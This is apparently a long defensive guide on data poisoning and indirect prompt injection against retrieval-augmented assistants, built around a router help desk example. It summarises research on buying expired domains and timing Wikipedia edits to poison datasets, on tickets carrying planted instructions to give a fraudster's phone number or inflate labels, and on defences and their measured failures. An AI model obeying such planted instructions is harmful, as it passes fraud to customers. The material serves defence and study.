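A content hash is a short code that a program calculates from the text. With SHA-256, a standard method, changing one digit of the phone number produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same code. The company should store the hash where people who can edit the ticket cannot edit the hash. If the company splits documents into passages, each passage needs its own hash and a link to the original document.

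A matching hash shows integrity, meaning that the text has not changed since the company calculated the hash. A digital signature can also show origin, because the author signs the hash with a private key and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature. Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the text is true. The fraudster's ticket could have an unchanged hash and the right account number and still contain a false support number.

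NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends content credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin and edits, but notes that they cannot show whether the content is true. It also recommends keeping a signed database of data origins, where people can add entries but not alter old ones, and having whoever makes a change sign the new version. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers. The guidance does not test how well its recommended practices work.

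### Web pages that change after a dataset lists them

Maintainers of many image datasets publish only lists of captions and web addresses because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who trains on one must download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainer made the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how a stranger could change what people download.

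Their first attack, split-view poisoning, uses expired domain names. If a website's owner stops paying for the name, somebody else can buy it and put a different image at the address listed in the dataset. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets they first studied. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. New datasets are vulnerable too. The developers of COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect its list, so by the day it came out, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total.

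Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving altered images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen image as intended 60% of the time, although the attacker could not change any captions.

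In the second attack, frontrunning, the attacker needs to control a page only briefly. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers usually train on the snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes twice a month. If a malicious edit is online when the snapshot program copies the page, it stays in that snapshot permanently. The program copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady rate, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a page.

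An edit must go online before the program copies the page and still be there when it does. Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of edits that would meet both conditions as

A(a) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ [1 − p_rev(i, a)] · 1[ t̂ᵢ + a ≤ tᵢ ]

D is the set of articles, and t̂ᵢ and tᵢ are the predicted and actual copying times for article i. The attacker shifts every edit by a, where a negative a means an earlier edit. p_rev is the probability that an editor reverts the change before the copy, and 1[·] equals 1 if the edit is in time and 0 otherwise. An earlier edit is less likely to miss the copy but gives editors longer to notice it. With the best value of a, the estimate for the English Wikipedia was 6.5%, which the PoisonedRAG paper cites. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

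The researchers calculated these figures from past edits and did not edit Wikipedia. Bans and edit limits would probably prevent an attacker from reaching 6.5% of articles, but a backdoor in a generator may need only a few hundred documents. A fraudster could time a help desk ticket in the same way. If the company copies new tickets into its training set at 02:00, a ticket filed at 01:55 gets in before any employee reads it.

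Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison two of the image datasets, and found none. In one dataset, a single domain matched the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who was serving adverts.

### Hashes and delayed snapshots

A dataset maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image alongside the image's address. The downloader then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This works only if the maintainer calculated the hash before an attacker took over the domain hosting the image.

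The check also discards files with harmless changes, such as resized images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. A strict check would throw away about 60% of the surviving images. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to match one. The router company can avoid this trade-off by storing its own copy of each web page and training on that.

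In a later revision of their paper, Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets had begun to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images. Two older datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them. The researchers added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

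Hash checks don't stop frontrunning, because the snapshot itself contains the malicious edit and would match its hash. If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, attackers could no longer time their edits. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before release. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors revert 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would cut the number left in the snapshot to a fifth. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report a change to the snapshot process.

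The help desk could easily adopt the delay, for example by keeping new tickets out of training for two weeks while still making them searchable. This would give staff time to spot a false phone number. A delay does not help with text that looks valid to every reader, such as the pairs in the grammar backdoor.

### Finding the passages behind a wrong answer

When a customer reports a wrong answer, the company has to find out which passages caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this called RAGForensics, which starts from the question and the wrong answer. It retrieves the top five passages and uses a language model to flag any that are meant to produce that answer, true or not. It sets aside the flagged passages and retrieves again, stopping once it has found five that the model has not flagged.

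Across three attacks and three datasets, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. Its developers also tested two adaptive attacks. One added a sentence to the planted passage claiming that it would lead to the correct answer, and the other added the correct answer itself. The tool still missed less than 5% of planted passages.

A second tool from largely the same team, RAGOrigin, did much better on other attacks. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, first choose which passages to examine. They give the generator the top five passages, then the next five, and so on, until at least half of these groups no longer produce the wrong answer. If the first three groups produce it and the next three do not, the tool examines 30 passages. Each passage u then gets a score:

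RS(u) = [ ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u) ] / 3

ES is the similarity the retriever computes between the passage and the question. SC measures how well a small language model predicts the question from the passage, and GC measures how well it predicts the wrong answer from the passage and the question. The tool puts all three on a common scale before averaging them. For the wifi question, the manual page would score high on ES and SC but low on GC, while the fraudster's ticket would score high on all three. A clustering method then divides the passages into two groups, and the tool flags the group with the higher average score.

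In the main tests of nine attacks on five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the legitimate passages it examined and missed less than 1% of the planted ones. Tracing each wrong answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs. RAGForensics performed poorly against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. Under one of these, Phantom, it missed 79% of planted passages on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA, because instructions in the passages misled the model that judged them.

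The earlier adaptive tests had not revealed this weakness, so developers' own attacks on their tools are weak evidence of security. The same caution applies to RAGOrigin, whose developers tested it against three attacks they had designed themselves. They added honest text, poison for a second question, or optimised words to the planted passages, and the tool still classified at least 97% of passages correctly on Natural Questions.

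Both tools also depend on honest reports. If a fraudster complains that the company's real support number is wrong, the tool will probably identify the manual page that contains it, and staff who trust the result may delete the page. The clustering step in RAGOrigin always produces a suspect group, even if no passage caused the generator's mistake. Staff therefore need to read the flagged passages before deleting anything. For RAGForensics, Zhang and colleagues also suggest removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the passages probably did not cause it.

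Some poisoned answers will never lead to a complaint. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned answers from the generator's internal activity, but it does not identify which passage caused them.

### Why effects in trained weights are harder to trace

To test whether a passage in the corpus caused an answer, the company can remove it and ask again. If the cause is in the weights, the equivalent test requires retraining:

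I(S) = f(D) − f(D without S)

D is the training set, S is a group of examples under suspicion, and f is how often a model trained on the given data gives the fraudster's number. To test each of 1,000 examples separately, the company would have to train 1,000 more models. Even then it might miss the cause, because removing one of five planted tickets has no effect if any four are enough to teach the behaviour.

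Training is also partly random, as the widely differing runs of the attack on command-writing agents showed. A large difference between two models may therefore be due to chance rather than the removed examples, so the company would have to repeat each test several times.

Gradients offer an approximate method that requires less computation. A small training step on example z changes a measured behaviour f by about

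Δf ≈ −η ∇f · ∇L(z)

where η is the step size, L(z) is the loss on the example, and ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. Examples with large positive values of Δf are suspects. However, the result is only valid near the weights at which the company calculates it, and the example may have had its effect much earlier in training. As Zhang and colleagues point out in the RAGForensics paper, existing methods for tracing poisoned training data need gradients or parameters. A company that rents a closed model has neither.

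Searching the text of the training examples can't replace records of where they came from. In subliminal learning, the examples that pass on a trait have no visible connection with it. Even in an ordinary attack, tracing may lead only to a query that a model wrote, and the company still needs a record of which ticket the model read. Good records also make the retraining test more practical. If the 1,000 examples come from 20 sources, the company can leave out one source at a time and train 20 models, plus repeats.

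### Rolling back a compromised source

Suppose the help desk's corpus includes 40 pages from a hobbyist's website about routers. The domain expired on 3 March and a stranger bought it, but the company didn't find out until 20 June. In the meantime, it trained version 7 of its retriever on 1 April and version 8 on 1 June, both with about 1,000 queries.

The company uses the document records to compare each page's hash with the hash of the last copy from before 3 March. Of the 40 pages, 28 are unchanged, so the company can keep its stored copies of them and stop collecting new ones. The other 12 have changed, and the company has cut them into 30 passages. It then uses the label records to find everything that depends on those passages. The numbers in the table are invented.

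| What the company finds | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in the search index | 30 | Deletes them, their vectors and any saved answers that used them |
| Synthetic queries that a model wrote from the passages | 14 | Deletes the pairs |
| Other queries for which a labelling model made one of the passages a positive | 6 | Removes the passage from the example |
| Queries with one of the passages as a hard negative | 25 | Removes the passage and mines a replacement |
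| Labels for other passages in the same labelling prompts | 744 | Has the model grade them again |
| Generator training answers that a model wrote from the passages | 9 | Deletes them and writes new answers from the manual |
| Models trained on any of this material | Retriever versions 7 and 8, and one generator | Withdraws them, restores the earlier versions and retrains |

The planted passage may have influenced 744 labels, because it appeared in 31 prompts with 24 other passages in each. Regrading those passages would cost less than a dollar at the prices Thakur and colleagues reported.

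The company should not restore the old label "irrelevant" to the six promoted passages, because they could then dominate training as hard negatives, as the planted ticket did. Some of the 14 synthetic queries may be real customer questions, and the company can keep those if an employee chooses a new positive from the manual.

The retriever needs more than a cleaned training set. If the company used version 7 to choose hard negatives for version 8, the compromised pages may have influenced examples that contain no text from the website. The company should mine the hard negatives again with version 6. It also needs version 6's document vectors, because a retriever cannot search vectors that a different version produced. If the company kept version 6's index, it can restore service the same day after removing the 30 passages and adding newer documents. Otherwise, it has to encode the whole corpus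 again.

Continuing to train version 8 on clean data would be less reliable than starting from version 6. In the experiments on generators, clean training weakened some backdoors much faster than others, and nobody has run the equivalent test on retrievers. With only 1,000 queries, retraining takes so little compute that the company doesn't need to take the risk.

A company without these records could search its training set for sentences from the 12 changed pages. That would find copied text but miss queries that a model had worded differently. The safe alternative would be to discard every synthetic query and label created since 3 March, including the good ones.

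### Trust tiers and quotas

Trust tiers limit what a source can affect before anyone knows whether it is trustworthy. The router company could take positives from manuals without further checks, take them from tickets only after an employee had read the tickets, and allow public web pages in search results but not in training. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) list source allowlists and provenance labels among the defences against attackers who control web pages or tickets, but they do not measure how well these defences work.

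Derived material should have the same tier as its least trusted source. If a trusted model writes a query from a ticket, the resulting pair belongs in the ticket tier. Otherwise, a fraudster's text would gain trust by passing through the labelling model.

Quotas limit how much training data each source can supply. A fixed number is safer than a percentage for the generator because, in the experiments on generators, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. A 1% quota allows ten examples from one source in a set of 1,000, but 1,000 in a set of 100,000. As with the cap on promotions, the company should count linked accounts, such as those that share a payment card, as one source.

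A trusted source can also be compromised. The hobbyist's website may have been reliable for years before its domain changed hands, and somebody who steals an employee's password can edit a manual under that employee's name. The company should review a source's tier whenever its ownership or access rights change. It should also require a second employee to approve changes to phone numbers and links in manuals, because fraudsters most want to alter those details.

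### Signed datasets and models

A publisher can sign a whole dataset or model file as well as a single document. If somebody replaces a retriever on a download site with an altered copy, the publisher's signature will no longer match. This protects a company that already knows which publisher it trusts. However, an attacker can also sign a retriever that contains a backdoor, and that signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the attacker signed it.

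The NSA guidance therefore recommends asking suppliers for more than a signature. It recommends that developers of large general-purpose models describe their data sources and certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. This certification has limited value because a supplier that never looked for poisoned data could honestly provide it. A more useful record would list the exact versions of the datasets, the starting model and any teacher models, so that customers could check whether their model used one that later proved bad.

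Natanzi and Tang say a company should also plan for attacks by insiders, including employees who prevent a rollback, and they recommend audit logs and a separation of duties. In the help-desk example, the person who can change the training set should not be able to delete version 6 or the records from before 3 March.

### Missing records and small sources

Most companies will start with training data that has few of these records. They can still hash their current data, which will reveal later changes but not where the text came from or what happened to it earlier. Material of unknown origin belongs in the lowest tier until someone checks it. This may exclude much of an older training set, so a company could begin with the positives, which most directly affect what the retriever returns.

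Web collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, have no trusted original to compare with. Carlini and colleagues say any choice of which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best". They suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control more of them.

For text, a similar rule would exclude small honest sources. The only good explanation of a rare router fault may be on a hobbyist's page or in a single customer's ticket. A shared quota for all public web pages could have the same effect if large sites used it up. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier warning that filters can also erase the experiences of marginalised groups. The company can reserve part of the quota for small sources and have an employee check their claims. It can also keep their pages searchable while excluding them from training, so that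 a mistake about a page is easy to reverse.

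## Keeping retrieved text out of the system prompt

The router company's records may show that a stranger wrote a ticket, but the generator receives only the prompt. If the company pastes the ticket into the system prompt, any instruction in the ticket carries the developer's authority. Keeping retrieved text out of the system prompt is the simplest defence against indirect prompt injection, and it takes almost no work.

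The placement of retrieved text matters because a language model reads its whole prompt as one sequence, and only training makes it rank the system prompt above the rest. A computer can mark an area of memory as data so that the processor will not run anything stored there. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that current language models have no such built-in mechanism.

People hide prompt injections in real documents. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a study that found them in around 1% of about 200,000 résumés collected by a commercial screening company.

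### Where each piece of the prompt belongs

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers not to put untrusted variables in developer messages. A variable is a slot in a template that a program fills in for each request. The model gives developer messages precedence over user messages, so an attacker has the most control when their text gets into a developer message. OpenAI recommends passing untrusted text through user messages instead. The table applies this advice to the help desk.

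| Text | Who can write it | Unsafe place | Safer place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the assistant | The company | None | Developer message |
| Customer's question | The customer | Developer message | User message |
| Retrieved passages | Staff, customers, website owners | Developer message, under a heading such as "Background" | Tool result, or a marked part of the user message |
| Customer names, ticket titles, file names | Customers, website owners | Slots in the developer message | With the passages |
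| Summaries of earlier tickets | A model that has read untrusted text | Developer message, as the assistant's "memory" | With the passages |

The last two rows are easy to overlook. A customer can type an instruction into the name field, and a summary can repeat an instruction from the ticket it summarises.

A tool result is a message that gives the model the output of a search program or other tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI ranks messages. System messages from the model's provider come first, then developer messages (where the help desk's system prompt goes), then user messages, and tool results last. A ticket is therefore better placed in a tool result than in the user message, where it would have the same rank as the customer's question. Guo and colleagues told a monitoring model that when two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later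 one wins, so a developer who has to use the user message should put the question after the passages.

Ranking only settles conflicts, however. Guo and colleagues go through the messages from the highest rank to the lowest and apply this rule:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Cᵢ is the set of answers that message i allows, and Bᵢ is the set of answers still acceptable after message i. Suppose the developer message allows only support numbers from the company's list. If a ticket orders the assistant to give a different number, no answer can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the ticket's order. But if the developer message doesn't mention links, a ticket's order to end every answer with a certain link doesn't conflict with it, so under this rule the model should follow that order.

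GPT-5 has shown this weakness in tests. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted commands in the files and program outputs that agents read while working on 40 computing tasks. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, but the planted command also influenced its actions in 26.3%. It often treated the command as a necessary step of the task. The help desk's developer message should therefore state that retrieved passages are reference material and that no instruction in them applies to the assistant.

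Putting retrieved text in a low-ranked role protects even strong models unevenly. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested several commercial models, since replaced by newer ones, by planting orders in tool results. On AgentDojo, which sets tasks using tools such as email and banking, the orders succeeded in 0.2% of cases with GPT-5 and 2.3% with Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, which adds an unrelated instruction to a piece of text, they succeeded in 52.6% and 74.6% of cases respectively. One likely reason is that SEP's orders are harmless side tasks, while AgentDojo's ask for harmful actions. An order to mention a phone number looks more like those in SEP.

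### A safer labelling prompt

The same mistake can put wrong labels into a training set. Suppose the company builds its labelling prompt as one block of text: the grading scale, then the query, then the ticket. If the ticket ends with an order to award the top grade, it reads like the last line of the grading instructions. Vo and colleagues found in experiments that planted instructions can greatly raise a labeller's error rate.

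ResumeShield contains a prompt that the company could adapt. A résumé screener has much the same problem as a relevance labeller, because both grade text whose author may want a high grade. Barach puts the operator's instructions in one section and the résumé in another, with markers at the start and end of the résumé. The instructions section also includes a warning that the candidate's text is untrusted. A program removes any copies of the markers from the résumé before adding it to the prompt. Otherwise, a candidate could close the résumé section early and add text that looks like the operator's instructions.

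| Part of the labelling task | One-block prompt | Separated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grading scale | At the top of the block | Alone in the developer message, with a rule that nothing in a passage can change it |
| Query | Below the scale | In a marked field of a lower-ranked message |
| Passage | Below the query, with its title | In a second marked field, title included, after a program has removed any copies of the markers |
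| Answer | Free text, from which a program extracts a grade | One digit from 0 to 3 |

The query needs its own field because a customer may have typed it, or a model may have written it from a ticket.

In a labelling prompt that holds up to 25 passages, like Thakur and colleagues', one ticket could contain an instruction to give all the others low grades. If the company grades each ticket in a separate prompt, alongside the trusted manual page, an instruction can affect only the grade of the ticket that contains it. This takes up to 25 model calls instead of one.

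A model that writes training queries cannot answer with a digit, but the company can reject any query that contains a link or a phone number. If the labeller copies the sentences that answer the query, as in Choi and colleagues' method, a program can check that those sentences appear in the passage. These checks are inferred from how the attacks work. ResumeShield tests hiring decisions, so its results don't show how many relevance labels the separated prompt would protect.

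### Marking and encoding the passages

A company that rents a hosted model can't retrain it, but it can change how the passages look. At Microsoft, Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character. Encoding uses a scheme such as base64 to convert the document into a string that the model has to decode. In each case the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the document.

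The tests used GPT models from 2023 and 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, the instruction succeeded about 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt barely changed the success rate, while delimiters cut it roughly in half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents, which is closer to RAG, the instruction succeeded 8.0% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

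Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them sharply, though GPT-4 could handle encoded text on most tasks. Hines and colleagues note that datamarking may not suit text such as code, which would include configuration commands in a router manual. The attack was simple, and the documents did not imitate the markings. Hines and colleagues warn that an attacker who learned the system prompt could easily defeat delimiters by adding their own.

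Barach compared markers with filters on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contained planted instructions. Half of these instructions were worded to avoid the filters. Three filters together (one for hidden text, one for disguised characters and one for known phrases) let 16.7% of the attacks succeed, whereas markers alone let none succeed.

The screener in this test was an ordinary program that Barach wrote to ignore orders between the markers, so the zero is not evidence about language models. Barach acknowledges this and expects a hosted model to respect markers only partly. The filters' failures are more informative because they show that reworded orders can get through. The filter for hidden text is still worth copying. It keeps only the words that a browser would display, so an order in white letters on a white background cannot reach the help desk.

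INFUSE tested markers with real models. Nguyen and colleagues planted commands in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives, then marked everything an agent read with its type. They compared these markers with other defences on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, chosen because undefended agents did badly on them. The table gives the average over five models.

| Defence | Planted command influenced the agent |
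|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| A separate classifier blocks suspicious text | 43.8% or 44.0%, depending on the classifier |
| The model paraphrases the text before using it | 41.9% |
| Markers state what kind of text follows | 25.7% |
| Brackets around the user's task, with a reminder after every step to obey only that | 14.3% |

Markers helped every model, but not enough to rely on. They also lowered the task completion rate by 18.3 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. The reminders lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma but raised it by 42.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so a company has to test the effect on its own model. Paraphrasing made two of the models easier to attack.

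Reminders worked much better here than warnings did in the Spotlighting tests. This may be because newer models follow instructions more closely, or because Nguyen and colleagues repeated the reminder after every step instead of giving it once.

These percentages are approximate because some models were tested on only seven of the ten tasks under certain defences, and because GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had worked. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it missed 24 of the 60 runs that people considered compromised. Attack success also depends on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in the coding programs Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% succeeded again.

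### Fixed output fields between steps

Many assistants work in several steps, and an injected instruction that gets past the first step can reach later ones through its output. OpenAI recommends that each step return only fixed fields, such as a choice from a list. In the help desk, one model could read the ticket and return the router's model number, a fault category and whether the customer has already restarted the device. A second model, which can issue refunds, would see only those three fields.

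The protection depends on how much a field can hold. A grade from 0 to 3 has four possible values, so it carries at most 2 bits, too little to hold an instruction, but a 500-character "notes" field can hold a complete one. Fixed fields also leave out anything the developer didn't plan for, such as a customer's remark that the fault occurs only at night.

A correctly formatted value can still be wrong. The ticket can cause the first model to choose the wrong fault category, or the labeller to return a 3. OpenAI gives no measurements for this method and says that it reduces the risk but does not remove it.

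### Models trained to ignore orders in data

The methods so far rely on an ordinary model to keep trusted instructions separate from untrusted text. StruQ instead gave untrusted text its own message type and trained the model to follow instructions only from the trusted part. SecAlign added training on pairs of answers, one to the trusted request and one to the planted instruction. Chen and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, built on both methods to develop Meta-SecAlign.

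To make a training example, they take a request with its data and insert an unrelated instruction into the data. The request might be to summarise a ticket, and the ticket might contain the question "What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred answer is a summary, and the rejected one is about yoga. Training then minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where x is the prompt with the planted instruction, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. β is a positive number that the developer sets, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the summary and halves that of the yoga answer, the loss falls to 0.626.

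The original model writes the answers, which serve as synthetic labels. It produces y⁺ from the ticket without the planted instruction, and y⁻ from the planted instruction alone. It never has to recognise an attack, so even a model that is easy to fool can write correct labels. This works because the developers plant the instructions themselves and can leave them out. The help desk could not do this with real tickets, because it doesn't know which ones contain a planted instruction.

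Chen and colleagues compared three sources of answers, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model.

| Source of the training answers | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | Planted instruction succeeded on SEP |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained original model, for comparison | 59.8% | 99.7% |
| text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 36.2% |
| The model itself | 84.5% | 4.0% |

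GPT-5 is by far the strongest of the three sources, but training on its answers protected the model much less than training on the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the answers are in another model's style, some of the training goes into changing the model's style instead of teaching it the boundary.

SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction is often the user's real request, so these models returned nothing. Putting about half of the planted instructions at the start raised the share of completed tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%.

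The finished 70-billion-parameter model lost at most 2.7 points on any of the eight usefulness tests, and planted instructions succeeded in at most 4.0% of cases on the fixed attacks. Its large gain on AgentDojo over the original model is unusual, since three other models that Chen and colleagues trained with this method each lost one to two points there. In an independent test, Nguyen and colleagues found that the method cut the attack success rate from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

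A help desk needs a generator that can pass on instructions without following them, because a router manual is mostly instructions. This training seems to help with that too. When Chen and colleagues asked for paraphrases of sentences phrased as commands, the trained model paraphrased 78.9% of them correctly, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

### Training on ranked instructions

IH-Challenge, OpenAI's training set, trains models to follow the full ranking of messages instead of a single boundary between instructions and data. Each task has a simple rule, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, in a high-ranked message. An attacking model then writes a lower-ranked message to make the trained model break the rule. It tests several messages on the trained model's current version before choosing one, so the attacks get harder as training goes on.

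A short Python program checks each response against the rule, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for passing. The reward therefore doesn't depend on a language model that the attacker could fool, but training can only cover rules that a program can check. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) instead pairs two conflicting instructions for processing a text, and runs a program for each to produce the preferred and rejected answers.

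A model can learn to earn rewards by refusing anything that resembles an attack, without understanding the ranking. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. When they left these requests out, the model's average helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini obeyed the higher-ranked message in 94.1% of responses across 16 tests of ranked instructions, up from 84.1%. It resisted 100% of attacks in a fixed internal set of prompt injections, up from 44%, but on a public set its resistance rose only from 88% to 91%. Its science and mathematics scores did not fall. In ordinary chat, its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

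Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with little loss of capability. For the trained version, the extra defences in the same comparison brought small gains in robustness with a larger loss of capability, and some made both worse. A company that switches to a more resistant model should therefore retest its old reminders and markers.

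### Separation inside the network

Even in a model with trained roles, the word "call" starts out as the same list of numbers in a ticket as in the system prompt. The model has to work out from the surrounding text whether the word belongs to an order. ASIDE changes the numbers themselves. A language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, before any other processing. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens alone and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees, taking the numbers two at a time:

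(a, b) → (−b, a)

The inner product of the two versions is a(−b) + ba = 0, so they are at right angles however similar the texts are. The rotation adds no weights to train. The software assigns the role before the model processes any text, so a fake marker in a ticket cannot turn the ticket into an instruction.

Zverev and colleagues added this to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then trained them on ordinary instructions that contained no attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with markers and a prompt that explained which part was data. On one test of instructions planted in text, the average attack success rate was 14.7% for the comparison models and 4.9% with the change. On two other tests, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. The gains varied between models, and Llama 2 7B did slightly worse on the last test.

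To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues removed it from the embeddings of a planted instruction's tokens and changed nothing else. The model then followed the instruction almost twice as often. Usefulness scores stayed close to those of the comparison models, with one exception that they attribute to an unreliable test.

The method requires access to the model's code and weights, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it. Zverev and colleagues tested only conversations with a single request and response. In a longer help desk conversation, the assistant's earlier answers may contain text from a ticket, and the developer would have to decide which role to give those answers.

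### Attackers who adapt

Tests with fixed attacks overstate how well every one of these defences works. On the instruction-following test AlpacaFarm, fixed attacks succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model only 0.5% of the time, but an attack that used the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to append succeeded 47.1% of the time. The rate for the undefended model was 98.1%, so the training still blocked about half of the attacks. The company would face this kind of attacker if it used an open model, since anybody can download the weights.

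Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model, like existing defences, is vulnerable to attacks based on search and reinforcement learning. They cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against prompt injection. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition in 2026 whose entrants successfully attacked all 13 models, including leading commercial systems with their defences switched on.

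Guo and colleagues paid 127 workers to attack GPT-5-Mini, with bounties for success, and let them refine their attacks over many attempts. The attacks succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Using a second copy of the trained model to check each response lowered the trained model's rate to 7.1%. The tasks were of the same kinds as in training, so the rate for unfamiliar tasks could be higher. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to attack the finished one, and the attacking model's success rate kept climbing during that training.

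Several planted passages might also work together. For example, a fraudster could split an instruction across three tickets that support one another. Chen and colleagues list this among the attacks they did not test.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

If some injected instructions will always get through, the company can limit what they achieve. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an assistant to a customer-service employee whom strangers regularly try to deceive. A sensible employer caps the refunds the employee can give rather than expecting them to see through every lie. OpenAI applies the same idea to ChatGPT. If the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to an outside address, the software either shows the user the information and asks permission or blocks the transfer.

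OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering more than crude commands. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT, an email that read like a normal message about staff records. It worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI says most attacks of this kind fail because the model refuses, but it gives no rate.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, goes further and prevents untrusted text from determining the system's actions. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, CaMeL replaces the usual agent loop with an interpreter and a quarantined language model. It derives the rules on actions and data from the trusted request alone, and nothing the system reads later can change them. If a customer asks why the wifi keeps dropping, the rules might allow a search, a summary and a reply. An instruction in a ticket to issue a refund would have no effect, because the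 rules would not allow refunds.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a simplified version of CaMeL that checks an agent's commands against rules drawn from the user's task. It did not measurably change attack success in any of five models, and the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed fell from 54.0% to 31.5%. They stress that this result does not apply to the full CaMeL design. An agent that can run any command is also harder to control than a help desk with four or five possible actions, because harmful commands can look much like permitted work, as did many of the planted ones, which were small edits to configuration files.

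Keeping retrieved text out of the system prompt makes the assistant less flexible. Some honest requests depend on what a document contains, for example when a customer asks the assistant to follow whatever steps the manual gives for their model. Rules fixed in advance must either allow those steps or have the assistant refer the customer to an employee.

### False statements and poisoned weights

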